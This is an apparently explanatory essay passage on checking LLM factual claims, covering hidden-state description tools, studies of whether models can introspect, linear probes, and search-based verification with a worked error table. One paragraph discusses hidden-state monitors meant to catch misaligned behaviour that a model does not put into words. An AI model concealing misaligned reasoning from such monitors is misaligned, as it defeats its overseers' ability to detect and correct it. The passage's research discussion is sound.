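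In the reverse test, only the describing model had learned the invented facts. The other model's hidden states should therefore have revealed none of them, but the two methods still gave the "right" answers 12–50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got several tries. The tests used models of about eight billion weights and did not include natural language autoencoders, which are newer and may do better. Those tools would still need to pass the same kind of test before their descriptions could count as evidence of what a model knows.

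### Can a model report its own states?

If a model could inspect itself, it would not need a second model to describe it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, more often than chance would explain.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model might pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without knowing where the oddity comes from. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the hidden states. Three open-weight models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. The researchers couldn't directly test the Claude model from the original experiment because they had no access to it.

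They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. A classifier that received only the input text did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that they could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance. Some models may still be able to introspect, but these results weaken the case for treating "I'm sure I remember this" as a report of the model's internal state. The paper also notes that people often confabulate reasons for their own behaviour too.

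Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders when it audits models before release. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) argues that the company's need for monitors that inspect hidden states directly has become more urgent, because its newest model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. His team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Such a monitor can be useful if it picks up only the general theme of a model's thinking, but checking a fact such as a birthplace requires the details, which are the part that the autoencoders' descriptions most often get wrong.

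Some checks are also hard to use on long transcripts because they need so much computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes, and they consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A linear probe, by comparison, needs only one short calculation per token.

### Compared with looking it up

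Unlike any of the internal checks, a search can supply an answer the model never learned. It can also catch an error the model has learned thoroughly. Its drawbacks are cost, delay and limited coverage, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* gives speed and coverage as reasons to prefer probes for real-time use. If the obituary that mentions Duluth isn't online, a search for Halvorsen may turn up nothing, and a strict checker would then reject the true answer along with the false one.

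A model with a search engine also makes mistakes when it checks claims. The labelling system of Obeso and colleagues caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct entities, which is no better than the imaginary detector in the arithmetic above. Newer models may well search more carefully than Claude 4 Sonnet did in 2025. But even when shown the top search result, the small models that Tran tested corrected only about a quarter of their persistent errors.

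Using the two together makes more sense. As an example, we can suppose that the search-based checker performs on the 1,000 claims with 100 errors as it did on the planted errors.

| Method | Claims looked up | False claims rejected | True claims wrongly rejected | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every claim | 1,000 | 81 | 142 | 19 |
| Look up only what the detector flags | 170 | 64 | 14 | 36 |

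Looking up only the flagged claims avoids 83% of the searches and wrongly rejects a tenth as many true claims, but it misses almost twice as many false ones. The calculation assumes that the detector and the search make unrelated mistakes. A probe trained on search-based labels would share some of the search's mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The saving may be worth the extra errors in a casual biography, but a lawyer should look up every citation in a legal filing, flagged or not, because one invented case can do serious damage.

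The source used for checking also matters. Someone who searches for Halvorsen's birthplace may find the widely copied page that lists Minneapolis, which may be where the model learned it. Ten copies of that page provide no more evidence than one, and correcting the error would take the obituary or a birth record.
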